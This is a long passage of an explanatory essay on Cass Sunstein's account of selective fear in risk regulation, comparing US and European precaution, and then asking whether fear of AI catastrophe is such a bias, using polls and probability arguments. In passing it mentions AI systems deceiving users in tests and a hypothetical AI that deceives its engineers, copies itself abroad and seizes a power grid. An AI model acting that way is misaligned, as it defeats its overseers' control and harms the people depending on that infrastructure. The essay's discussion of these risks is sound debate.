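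But Slovic reported in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that surveys found about as much concern over nuclear risks in France as in the United States. The French trusted the experts and officials in charge more than Americans did, and were more willing to leave decisions to them. They also had fewer ways to object. The French government launched its main nuclear programme in 1974 with little parliamentary debate, and a state-owned company ran the plants, while American opponents could challenge each licence at hearings and in court.

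The dates don't fit availability well either. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 happened much closer to France than to the United States, yet France went on opening reactors through the 1990s.

### Terrorism and climate change

American politics after 2001 fits the theory better. Sunstein points out that President George W. Bush and his staff constantly mentioned the September attacks when they asked for costly measures, including the Iraq war. Supporters of climate policy had no single event like that to cite. In a 2007 article comparing the two issues, he added that the war had already cost the United States more than the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, was likely to cost it.

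Sunstein doesn't attribute the whole contrast to availability. In the late 1990s, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that the country should keep improving the environment "regardless of cost", and 59 per cent supported the Kyoto treaty. But 52 per cent said they would not support it if it cost the average household $50 a month, and only 11 per cent would support it at $100 or more. On the estimates he cites, the treaty's costs to the United States would also have exceeded its benefits, while Europe would have gained overall. By contrast, President Reagan, who generally disliked regulation, supported strict precautions to protect the ozone layer, where government economists expected the benefits to the country to far exceed the costs.

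Sunstein predicted that if the United States took a stronger stand on climate change, it would probably be because of incidents that seemed to show serious harm. The country's largest climate law did not follow any one disaster. A Democratic Congress passed it in August 2022 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Congress repealed much of it in 2025. Party control explains this timing better than disasters do. However, the law relied mainly on subsidies, which fits Sunstein's point that Americans resist climate policy when they can see what it will cost them.

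### A hundred risks chosen at random

In *Comparing precaution in the United States and Europe*, Wiener and Rogers (2002) found Europe stricter on genetically modified crops, hormones in beef, guns and climate change, and the United States stricter on new medicines, nuclear energy, lead in petrol, smoking and teenage drinking. Many commentators have described Europe as precautionary and the United States as willing to wait for proof, a view that Wiener and Rogers attributed to a few famous disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food.

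Wiener and Rogers chose their own examples too. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* by choosing risks at random.

1. They gathered lists of risks from more than 200 sources, mostly academic studies of risk perception, and merged the duplicates. This left 2,878 different risks, from which they drew 100.
2. For every year from 1970 to 2004, two researchers separately judged who had the stricter rules on each risk. They gave +1 for Europe, −1 for the United States, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or they couldn't tell. They then agreed on a joint score.
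3. They averaged the 35 yearly scores for each risk. Suppose the United States restricted a solvent in 1975 and Europe overtook it in 1995. The solvent scores 0 for five years, −1 for twenty and +1 for ten, so its average is −10/35, or about −0.29.
4. They also calculated a version that gave less weight to scores they were unsure of.

The average for all 100 risks was 0.04 with these weights and −0.02 without them, and neither figure differed significantly from zero. Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990, but its lead in 2004 was still less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1. The table shows the results for individual risks.

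| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complicated | 12 |

The 33 ties include 12 risks for which the researchers found no information about regulation. They compared written rules, not enforcement, and counted every risk equally. If Europe were much stricter on a few enormous dangers and the United States slightly stricter on many trivial ones, the average would not show this difference.

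*The Reality of Precaution*, a 2011 book that grew out of this research, added case studies of particular hazards. In a summary of the book, also titled *The Reality of Precaution*, Fabry and Garbasso (2014) write that both sides apply precaution occasionally and selectively.

Vogel disagrees, finding in *The politics of precaution* (2012) that American rules were stricter from 1960 to 1990 and that European rules have been stricter since. He studied prominent disputes, so he and Hammitt's team could both be right. Europe may have become stricter on the hazards people argue about and changed little on the rest.

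The random sample supports Sunstein's claim that neither side is precautionary in general. His paralysis argument could not have established this, since a country that can't guard against every risk might still guard against more risks than its neighbour. The sample is evidence that governments are selective, but it doesn't explain how they choose which risks to guard against.

### Do nations see different risks?

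If salience explains the pattern, people in different countries should perceive different dangers, and their governments should respond accordingly. Weber and Ancker (2010) reviewed the research in *Risk Perceptions and Risk Attitudes in the United States and Europe* and found much better evidence about people's perceptions than about governments' responses.

In a study by Weber and Christopher Hsee, people in China, Germany, Poland and the United States said how risky various investments seemed and how much they would pay for them. The Chinese saw the least risk and offered the most, while Americans saw the most risk and offered the least. After the researchers allowed for these differences in perceived risk, people in all four countries were about equally willing to take risks.

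A country that restricts a product may therefore see more danger in it, rather than being more timid. But most of this evidence concerns money, and vivid memories may explain little of the difference in perceived risk. Weber and Hsee think Chinese investors see less risk because they expect relatives and friends to help if they lose money. In another experiment, Chinese participants took more risks than Americans with savings, but not with painkillers or term papers, where relatives couldn't make up the loss.

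Surveys of health and technology offer some support for salience as an explanation. Shortly after a local campaign about heroin, students in Hong Kong rated illicit drugs as more hazardous than Americans did. Japanese students saw nuclear hazards as old and well known, which researchers attributed to the atomic bombs of 1945.

Wiener and Rogers suggested that Europeans distrust genetically modified food because they see it as unnatural. Weber and Ancker also question this explanation, since it leaves open why Americans don't see it the same way. They conclude that public perceptions may partly explain what governments do, but leave the connection with transatlantic differences to further research.

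### Lobbies, courts, scandals and costs

Wiener and Rogers considered whether governments differ in what they regulate because they respond sensibly to different circumstances, or because of their political systems, risk perceptions, trade protection or legal systems. They found that none of these five explanations fits the whole pattern.

Lobbying by domestic producers seems to explain some regulations but not others. It should lead to rules that mostly burden foreign competitors, and Europe's ban on rBST, an artificial hormone that makes cows give more milk, looks like an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the hormone in 1993. European opponents worried about infected udders and antibiotics in milk, but also about small farms that could not compete. Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, said there was no ethical or health argument against the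 hormone. But such lobbying can't explain why American rules are stricter than European ones on cigarettes and new medicines, which American companies sell.

A country's legal system should affect how it regulates many risks at once. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled that the workplace safety agency had to demonstrate a "significant risk" before regulating, which helped make formal risk assessment the basis of American regulation. If the courts determined how strict regulation was, the United States should have become less strict relative to Europe after this ruling. In Hammitt and colleagues' scores it became, if anything, slightly stricter during the 1980s.

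A past crisis can make people warier of new risks through availability, since a scandal is easy to remember, but also by reducing their trust in government. Genetically modified food had no victims to remember, yet Vogel found that mad cow disease made Europeans more suspicious of it. People whose government had wrongly told them that beef was safe had reason to doubt its assurances about modified maize. A study of four western European countries, cited by Weber and Ancker, found that people with less trust perceived more risk, though the relationship was fairly weak.

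The United States was stricter than Europe about blood donors who might carry the human form of mad cow disease, even though most people who died of it lived in Britain. Availability would predict the opposite, since Europeans had more deaths to remember. Differences in exposure and in how many donors a ban would exclude explain the result. In 1999 the FDA told blood banks to turn away anyone who had spent six months or more in Britain between 1980 and 1996, which was likely to exclude only about 2 per cent of their donors. The same rule in Britain would have excluded nearly everyone, so Britain imported blood plasma instead. The two governments could have made these choices even if they were equally frightened.

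### Do officials share the public's biases?

Sunstein proposes insulating expert agencies from politics, an idea he and Kuran had also favoured. This helps only if officials judge risks better than the people pressing them to act.

Experts' ratings of risk follow annual deaths more closely than the public's do, but officials still show some of the other biases. In a study published in 2018, Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to more than 300 serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. They found that describing outcomes as losses rather than gains influenced the politicians as much as the citizens, and that the politicians were more attached to whatever policy the researchers called the status quo. In 2019 Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found several common biases among staff of the World Bank and Britain's development ministry,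 including a tendency to misread data that conflicted with their political views.

Professional training may not help much either. Weber and Ancker describe a study in which business students and security analysts in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States judged how risky various lotteries were. Their answers depended more on their culture than on their profession. The probability of losing influenced the two Western groups more, while the size of the loss influenced the two Chinese groups more.

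These studies did not involve decisions about pollution or medicines, but Viscusi and Hamilton studied Superfund clean-ups and concluded in 1999 that both political pressure and biases in risk perception had influenced the regulators.

Officials may also follow the public's fears without sharing them. In 1987 the EPA published *Unfinished Business*, in which about 75 of its managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems. They considered indoor air pollution and radon more serious than abandoned waste sites. But they found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched these rankings, largely because Congress had decided what the agency should work on. This is some of the best evidence that public fears reach policy.

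### Laws that outlast the memory

Homeowners tend to drop their flood insurance in the years after a flood, but a law stays in force until someone repeals it. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof that drugs worked. Both requirements are still in force, although few Americans now remember either disaster. Reformers had been pressing for stricter laws before each disaster, so the disasters helped existing proposals.

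No comparable event drew attention to patients waiting for new drugs until the AIDS epidemic. In 1988 more than 1,000 protesters gathered at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to medicines, and in 1992 the agency began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on earlier evidence. Once people could see who was dying during the delay, policy changed in the direction Sunstein would predict. But AIDS patients were also unusually well organised, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from their visibility.

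Even a very vivid event may not change the law. In 1996 a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, and Parliament banned almost all privately owned handguns the following year. In 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook, a school in Connecticut. A bill to extend background checks on gun buyers then won 54 votes in the US Senate, six fewer than it needed under Senate rules. The two countries probably responded differently because of the voting rule, the strength of the gun lobby and disagreement about the value of owning guns, since differences in salience can't explain it.

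### How much psychology explains

Nobody has calculated what share of regulation these biases account for. To do so, researchers would have to measure how salient each risk was in each country before the government acted, and compare that with costs, lobbying and the size of the danger. Hammitt and colleagues suggest using their scores to test explanations in this way.

Comparing Europe with the United States can't alone show whether these biases explain what governments regulate, because it misses biases that both share. European governments, like the United States, tightened their drug laws after thalidomide. If two governments react to the same frightening event with equally strict rules, the risk scores 0, as it would if neither had reacted.

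Comparing hazards within one country avoids this problem. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues published cost estimates for about 500 American life-saving measures. The median cost of saving one year of life was $23,000 for the aviation agency's measures, $78,000 for the highway safety agency's and $7.6 million for the EPA's. The EPA figure fits the public's fear of chemicals, but some environmental laws did not let the agency weigh costs, and the estimates ignored benefits such as healthier wildlife. The aviation figure doesn't fit, since dread of plane crashes should have led to expensive rules too.

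Salience seems to matter most for the timing of laws on prominent hazards, and public concern probably explains part of why toxic waste received more attention than indoor air. Salience is much less useful for explaining why countries differ, because costs, institutions and party politics often explain the same cases at least as well. For many less prominent risks, there may be too little public fear to explain how governments regulate them. Occupational risks were the largest group in the random sample (17 of the 100), and most voters probably have no opinion about how strictly the government should regulate them.

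## Is fear of AI catastrophe a case of selective fear?

Few voters have an opinion about workplace solvents, but many have one about whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Some commentators think fear of such a catastrophe is misplaced in just the way Sunstein describes. In *The Wrong Apocalypse*, the pseudonymous essayist Cymposium (2026) tries to explain "why we panicked about the robots and forgot about the weather".

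The accusation of selective fear combines two claims, that people worry too little about the climate and that they worry too much about AI. Surveys and experiments have found little sign that one worry drives out another, so the claim about AI has to be judged separately. It would be true if the fear came mainly from vivid stories and strong feelings and went well beyond what the evidence supports.

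### Science fiction and moral panic

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded an online school for AI, made this charge in October 2024. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he wrote that some people who know AI well describe takeover scenarios "based less on science than science fiction". He thought they had incentives to do so, since a company can excite investors by calling its technology powerful enough to destroy the world, or persuade governments to put heavy burdens on its competitors. Ng had also seen people give mild warnings, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. He argued that the wish to stay consistent with their earlier statements then keeps some of them going.

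The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the reasoning behind warnings of AI catastrophe. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complains that those who issue them ignore all knowledge outside "the theater of the imagination" and build long chains of abstract argument, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another".

Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun mainly object that constant warnings make people feel helpless. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes Pinker on the psychological effects of "the drumbeat of doom", and in The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, LeCun calls the doomsayers "apocalyptic cults". They may be right, but a warning can be accurate even if it demoralises people.

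In *Existential Risk?*, Ng also endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off "a predictable moral panic". He mentions a website of old fears, including one that elevators would cause brain fever. This argument relies on a track record rather than a bias, and it would be a good one if the record were complete. But a collection of silly fears leaves out correct warnings, such as those about asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons, and no record could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it.

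### A danger nobody has seen

Fiction could raise fear of AI catastrophe through the availability heuristic. Students who imagined an illness with easily pictured symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and films have made a robot uprising easy to picture. But the heuristic could also lead people to fear AI catastrophe too little.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argues that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because "humanity has never yet encountered an extinction event". He draws on research on flood plains, where residents tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. When engineers build a dam, the small floods stop, and people feel safer and take fewer precautions. The rare large flood then does so much damage that the average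 yearly loss goes up.

Small failures of AI could mislead people in either direction. If an AI system deceives its users in a test, one reader may expect worse to come, while another may conclude that failures won't get much worse. An opinion piece in China Daily (2026) complains that "AI doomers leap from such incidents" to the conclusion that humanity is in danger. On Yudkowsky's account, the opposite error should be at least as common, but neither source measures how often people make either one.

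The availability heuristic predicts too much fear of AI catastrophe if people judge the risk by how easily they can picture a disaster, and too little if they judge it by the disasters they remember. Even the effect of fiction is uncertain, since Yudkowsky points out that the world is usually saved in films. Researchers could test this effect by showing some people a film scene and giving others a plain argument with the same information, then asking both groups how likely a catastrophe is.

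Public attention has moved roughly as availability would predict. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) recalls that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that the public then "moved on" and began using AI for work and birthday parties. By September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that the debate about extinction had spread well beyond specialists. AI systems became much more capable during the quiet period, so attention doesn't seem to have followed the danger closely. This is as much a reason to think people worried too little during the quiet period as to think they worried too much before it.

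### Copying other people's fear, or their calm

In an availability cascade, people treat one another's alarm as evidence. Axios reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, that Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". If these three relied partly on one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, just as the agreement among Ames's neighbours about the waste dump was.

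Calm can spread in the same way. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which smoke came into a room under a door. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent left to report it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, someone reported the smoke only 38 per cent of the time. Of the participants who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent reported it. Each person looked to see whether anyone else was worried, and saw people trying to seem composed. Someone who reasons that AI can't be very dangerous, because otherwise more people would be doing something about it, may be making the same mistake.

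### Long chains and many routes

Pinker's complaint about dubious assumptions has some experimental support. Yudkowsky describes a study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about 1983. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group gave the higher probability.

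This is the *conjunction fallacy*. Every future with both an invasion and a break in relations includes a break in relations, so the combination can't be more likely than the break alone. People seem to find the longer story more believable because the invasion would explain the break. A detailed account of how an AI deceives its engineers, copies itself abroad and seizes a country's power grid could likewise seem more probable than the simple claim that AI will cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky admits that he once made a similar mistake. He used to say there was a 90 per cent chance that someone would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018, but by 2008 he considered this "complete gibberish".

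But he also argues that the total risk of extinction depends on many possible routes, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. The estimated probability therefore depends heavily on whether a catastrophe requires several things to happen together or only one of them.

1. Suppose a scenario needs five steps, each with a 50 per cent chance given the ones before. The whole scenario has a probability of 0.5 multiplied by itself five times, or about 3 per cent.
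2. If each step has an 80 per cent chance instead, the probability is about 33 per cent. Modest disagreements about the steps therefore produce a tenfold disagreement about the result.
3. Now suppose there are five separate routes to catastrophe, each with a 3 per cent chance and independent of the others. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe is about 15 per cent.
4. If the five routes share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the total is only about 6 per cent.

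Pinker's objection therefore works against anyone who puts a high probability on one detailed story, but it is weaker against someone who thinks there are many routes to catastrophe with little in common. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, took roughly this second position before a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he said that researchers disagree about the scenarios, but that for all the bad ones "there are computer science arguments explaining how it could happen".

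Vivid stories may also draw attention to the wrong routes to catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh suspects that people who debate AI safety think too narrowly about how an existential threat could arise, and counts a widespread loss of human autonomy as one such threat. Someone who pictures a robot uprising could overestimate its likelihood and still underestimate the overall danger.

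Reassurance can have the same fault. Suppose a company says its AI is safe because of five safeguards, all of which have to work. If each is 90 per cent reliable and they fail independently, the chance that all five work is only 59 per cent. A longer list sounds more convincing, although each added condition is another that can fail.

### Ten per cent and one in a million

Whether someone who fears AI is guilty of probability neglect depends on the probability she has in mind.

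In a world of about eight billion people, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, while a one in a million chance means 8,000. Someone who considers the odds should therefore support far more costly precautions against the first risk than against the second. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports preventing catastrophes, without any appeal to the far future. The figure of $5 million per life from the Superfund research can illustrate their point. Among 340 million Americans, a one in a million chance of extinction means 340 expected deaths, so a measure that removed the whole risk would be worth up to $1.7 billion. If the chance were 10 per cent, the measure would be worth up to $170 trillion, several times what the country produces in a year.

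Hinton's estimate shows why the charge of probability neglect fails. A person who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction and wants strong precautions is responding to the probability. Critics who think her estimate is far too high are accusing her of a different error, and they have to explain what is wrong with the estimate.

The charge of neglecting probability may succeed against someone who says only that extinction would be so terrible that we must prevent it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, raised a similar concern when he endorsed a principle about planning for catastrophic risks from AI. He told the Future of Life Institute that the principle made him uneasy because of "an implicit premise" that the probability was significant. To test whether someone is neglecting probability, we could ask what she would support if the chance were one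 in a million. If she would accept much weaker measures, the odds matter to her. If her answer stays the same, she is either neglecting probability or placing an enormous value on humanity's future, and we would have to ask which. In the arsenic experiment, the gruesome description made people so insensitive to probability that, if the same pattern held here, they would give a 10 per cent chance only about twice the weight of a one-in-a-million chance.

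Given these numbers, the other biases on Sunstein's list probably matter less. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* applies his remarks on loss aversion and the love of nature to precaution about AI. But even the highest common estimate of loss aversion makes a loss count only 2.25 times as much as a gain, far less than a 100,000-fold disagreement about probability. A preference for natural risks might make people fear AI more than an equally likely natural pandemic, but it isn't evidence about whether either is likely.

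### How sure does a sceptic have to be?

The philosopher Huw Price accuses the sceptics of neglecting probability too. In *Big bang, low bar*, he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks commentators who dismiss AI catastrophe as "purely hypothetical", or as a distraction, don't ask whether it is that improbable. They would need to show that the risk is extremely small, not just doubt that it is large.

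Price uses commercial flying as a rough benchmark. About 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year works out to around one accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the risk we should accept from a technology that might end the human species. Critics can't reply that experts disagree, because that disagreement is itself a reason to doubt that the risk is below one in 10 million.

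Confident reassurances also have a poor record. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Yudkowsky cites a study in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right only 90 per cent of the time. He suggests treating an expert's million-to-one estimate as closer to 20 to 1 when it isn't based on good data or a well-tested model.

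Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that his reasoning is mistaken, in which case the real risk is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then at least 1/20 × 1/100, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times his estimate. The 1 per cent is invented, but any figure that isn't tiny would also put the overall risk far above his estimate. The same research should also worry people who are nearly certain of doom. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and such a confident forecast about a technology nobody has built needs very strong arguments. Yudkowsky himself warned in 2008 against applying findings about overconfidence only to one's opponents.

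Many imagined disasters have a chance of more than one in 10 million, so a bar this low would bring back the strong precautionary principle if every risk that cleared it justified a ban. Price mostly avoids this problem by asking people to take the risk seriously and keep watching it, which is much less burdensome than a ban. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that restrictions based on "anticipated harms" need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated ones. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their software. One can accept both Price's low bar for investigating a danger and their higher bar for restricting a technology. But AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly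 Abnormal Technology* disputes an earlier version of Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and rejects setting some risks apart as "speculative" and giving them less priority.

Kapoor and Narayanan's case doesn't depend on anyone's psychology. It could be right even if everyone who fears AI reasons perfectly.

### What Sunstein says about AI

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein treats AI as a possible case of uncertainty, for which nobody can assign probabilities. Readers of his earlier work might have expected him to explain fear of AI by availability and probability neglect instead. Under the heading *'We simply do not know'*, a phrase from the economist John Maynard Keynes, he rejects the common, comforting argument that AI won't do horrific harm because past inventions didn't. He doubts that we should trust this inference when we know so little about the future.

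He then asks how likely it is that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years ("Is the right number 10%? 20%? 40%? 60%?") and sees no basis for an answer. If he is right, Hinton's 10 per cent is as hard to defend as a sceptic's one in a million. People also can't neglect a probability that nobody knows, so the charge of probability neglect would be much weaker.

In the abstract of *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein says it is generally "a terrible idea" for governments to follow a rule of always guarding against the worst case. He finds the rule attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable". In discussing uncertainty, he builds on Gardiner's condition that people give up little by following the rule. He also thinks complete uncertainty is rare, and notes that nuclear power and modified crops, which philosophers once used as examples for the rule,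 now "look badly out of date". Still, where a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he considers it "reasonable to take strong protective measures", even if that means taking too many precautions. He names AI as one possible case.

This doesn't contradict his paralysis argument, because he compares the risks of each option instead of treating precaution as safe. It also shows that someone can accept his theory of public fear without dismissing the fear of AI catastrophe.

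### When the source of a belief matters

Ng's remarks about incentives are a *debunking argument*. Someone who makes such an argument attributes a belief to a cause unrelated to whether it is true, and concludes that the believer has no good reason to hold it.

A thermometer stuck at 30 degrees shows 30 whatever the weather, so we should ignore it. The temperature may still be 30, but we need a working thermometer to find out. In the same way, if a woman fears AI only because she saw a frightening film as a child, her fear is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. She should judge the risk from the remaining evidence, which could support a low estimate or a high one.

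Debunking arguments also work against optimism. AI companies and their investors profit when the public feels safe, most people would rather believe that their children have a future, and nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. In an email published in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), Pinker explained a hostile article by Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, by saying that Torres was "trying to make a career out of warning people" about AI. But Pinker had written a book about human progress, which gave him a stake in optimism. Ng's school teaches people to build AI, and Price used to be academic director of a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's existence. Disqualifying everyone with an interest would leave hardly anyone to consult.

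Commercial motives are also hard to identify. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, published a post about the dangers of superintelligence weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public. Some observers called it deliberate "fear marketing", according to Axios, while others called it a public relations disaster. The post isn't good evidence of a commercial motive if people can't agree on whether it helped the company.

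A debunking argument carries weight mainly when people have to take a claim on trust. If Amodei says there is a 25 per cent chance of things going very badly without showing how he got the number, his listeners are relying on his judgment, so anything that might distort it matters. His motives matter much less if he gives them an argument they can check. The critic also needs evidence that the supposed cause influenced the belief, and would have done so even if there were no danger. A debunking argument would work well against a company that issued alarming statements before every sale of shares, whatever its safety tests had found.

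Price similarly writes that a good procedure filters out attacks on people's motives unless these bear on "the credibility of the advice". Ng concedes in the same letter that motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance "ultimately carry the most weight". Yudkowsky goes further and asks, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" This seems slightly too strong, because nobody can yet point to the factual errors in a forecast about 2050. Listeners have to decide how far to trust the forecaster, and evidence of bias can help them.

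### What the two sides disagree about

If fear and optimism were mainly matters of temperament, we might expect the two sides to have little to say to each other about facts. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) examined the reasons people give, and they later extended their analysis to cover interviews up to March 2026.

1. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and company heads. Language models extracted the guests' conclusions about the risks of AI and the premises behind each conclusion, including unstated ones.
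2. The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgments.
3. They paired each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one by a different guest. In 7,526 pairs the two conclusions really conflicted.
4. For each pair, they looked for *root* disagreements, which are the ones that would make other disagreements disappear if the two guests settled them.

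The table compares the root disagreements with what we would expect if people disagreed equally often about every type of premise. The figures for definitions are what remains after subtracting the figures for the other four types.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
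| Value judgments | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitions | about 4% | about 5.5% |

Only 19 per cent of the root disagreements concern present facts, but the share rises to about 85 per cent if we count every question about how the world works or will work. The study has no category for psychological disagreements. A guest's claim that people fear AI because of films would count as a claim about a cause, so we can't tell from the study how often guests use debunking arguments.

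It also can't show what led the guests to their views. Truong and colleagues assume that speakers try to be coherent, not that they are sincere, and someone whose fear began with a film could later find a respectable argument for it. The guests are also unusual, and members of the public might give quite different reasons.

Among the guests, for example, LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control over a superintelligence. The models traced their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage done by a bad one, and whether past successes with countermeasures are relevant to a disaster that leaves no second chance. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable.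 Evidence about how quickly AI systems improve, and how well their safeguards hold as they do, bears directly on at least the first two questions, regardless of which man is more biased.

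## How the public and experts form their views of AI catastrophe

LeCun and Yampolskiy can defend their views of AI with technical arguments. Most poll respondents have never studied those arguments, so films and news stories may influence them more. If Sunstein's theory applies to public fear of AI catastrophe, that fear should be strong even among people who think a catastrophe is unlikely, and should jump after a memorable incident and then fade.

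### Belief without much alarm

Fewer Americans see human extinction as a high risk from AI than see several other harms that way. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33 per cent rated extinction a "high risk", compared with 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs and 54 per cent for growing economic inequality, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

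In Slovic's surveys, people thought the hazards they dreaded were riskier, and few outcomes are more dreadful than extinction. But someone who calls hacking a high risk probably means it is likely, not that it is worse than extinction. The polls described here mostly measured how concerned people were or how likely they thought a harm was. To place AI on Slovic's map of hazards, researchers would have to ask people to rate it for qualities such as dread and newness.

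People who expect AI to cause human extinction don't necessarily treat it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction, or 25 per cent of all voters polled, ranked other issues higher. The title's "don't care" is too strong, since someone can care about extinction and still put the cost of living first, or believe that no politician can prevent it.

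This is nearly the opposite of probability neglect. The law students who read about a gruesome cancer offered a lot of money to remove a tiny risk, whereas these voters say there is a large risk of the worst possible outcome but give it little priority. One explanation, from Weber's work on climate change, is that people seldom act on a danger they merely know about. Many of the voters also may not firmly believe what they told the pollster.

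The way answers shift with small changes in wording supports that suspicion. In mid-September, Politico asked 2,064 American adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The table compares these answers with those to other questions, including two that YouGov asked in Britain and in several Western countries.

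| What people said | Where | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity | Britain | 75% | YouGov |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | United States | 63% | The Blaze |
| There is a high risk of extinction from AI | United States | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| Extinction from AI is likely | United States | 27% | Jain |
| AI is one of the three likeliest causes of extinction | Several Western countries | 9–16% | YouGov |
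| AI is one of the two most important issues | United States | 6% | Jain |

The word "concerned" is especially hard to interpret, because someone may be very concerned about extinction whether she thinks it likely or almost impossible. We can't tell whether she is neglecting the probability unless the poll asks her to estimate it.

### Rising and falling worry since 2023

Asking the same question repeatedly can show whether worry fades. In April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter demanding a pause in AI development, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. When YouGov repeated the question that November, the total was 43 per cent. MarketingProfs reports that it had fallen to 36 per cent by the end of 2024, a larger drop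 than sampling error can easily explain.

In Britain, too, worry rose when warnings were in the news. In 2016, only 5 per cent of Britons chose robots or AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports a sudden 10-point rise in 2023.

American concern about AI fell even though AI systems became more capable between 2023 and the end of 2024, which fits the idea that people worry about what they have recently heard. But many Americans also began using chatbots during those months and saw nothing terrible happen. That gave anyone who had expected a disaster within a year or so good reason to worry less.

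Concern rose again between March and June 2025, according to YouGov. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026. Among conservatives it barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

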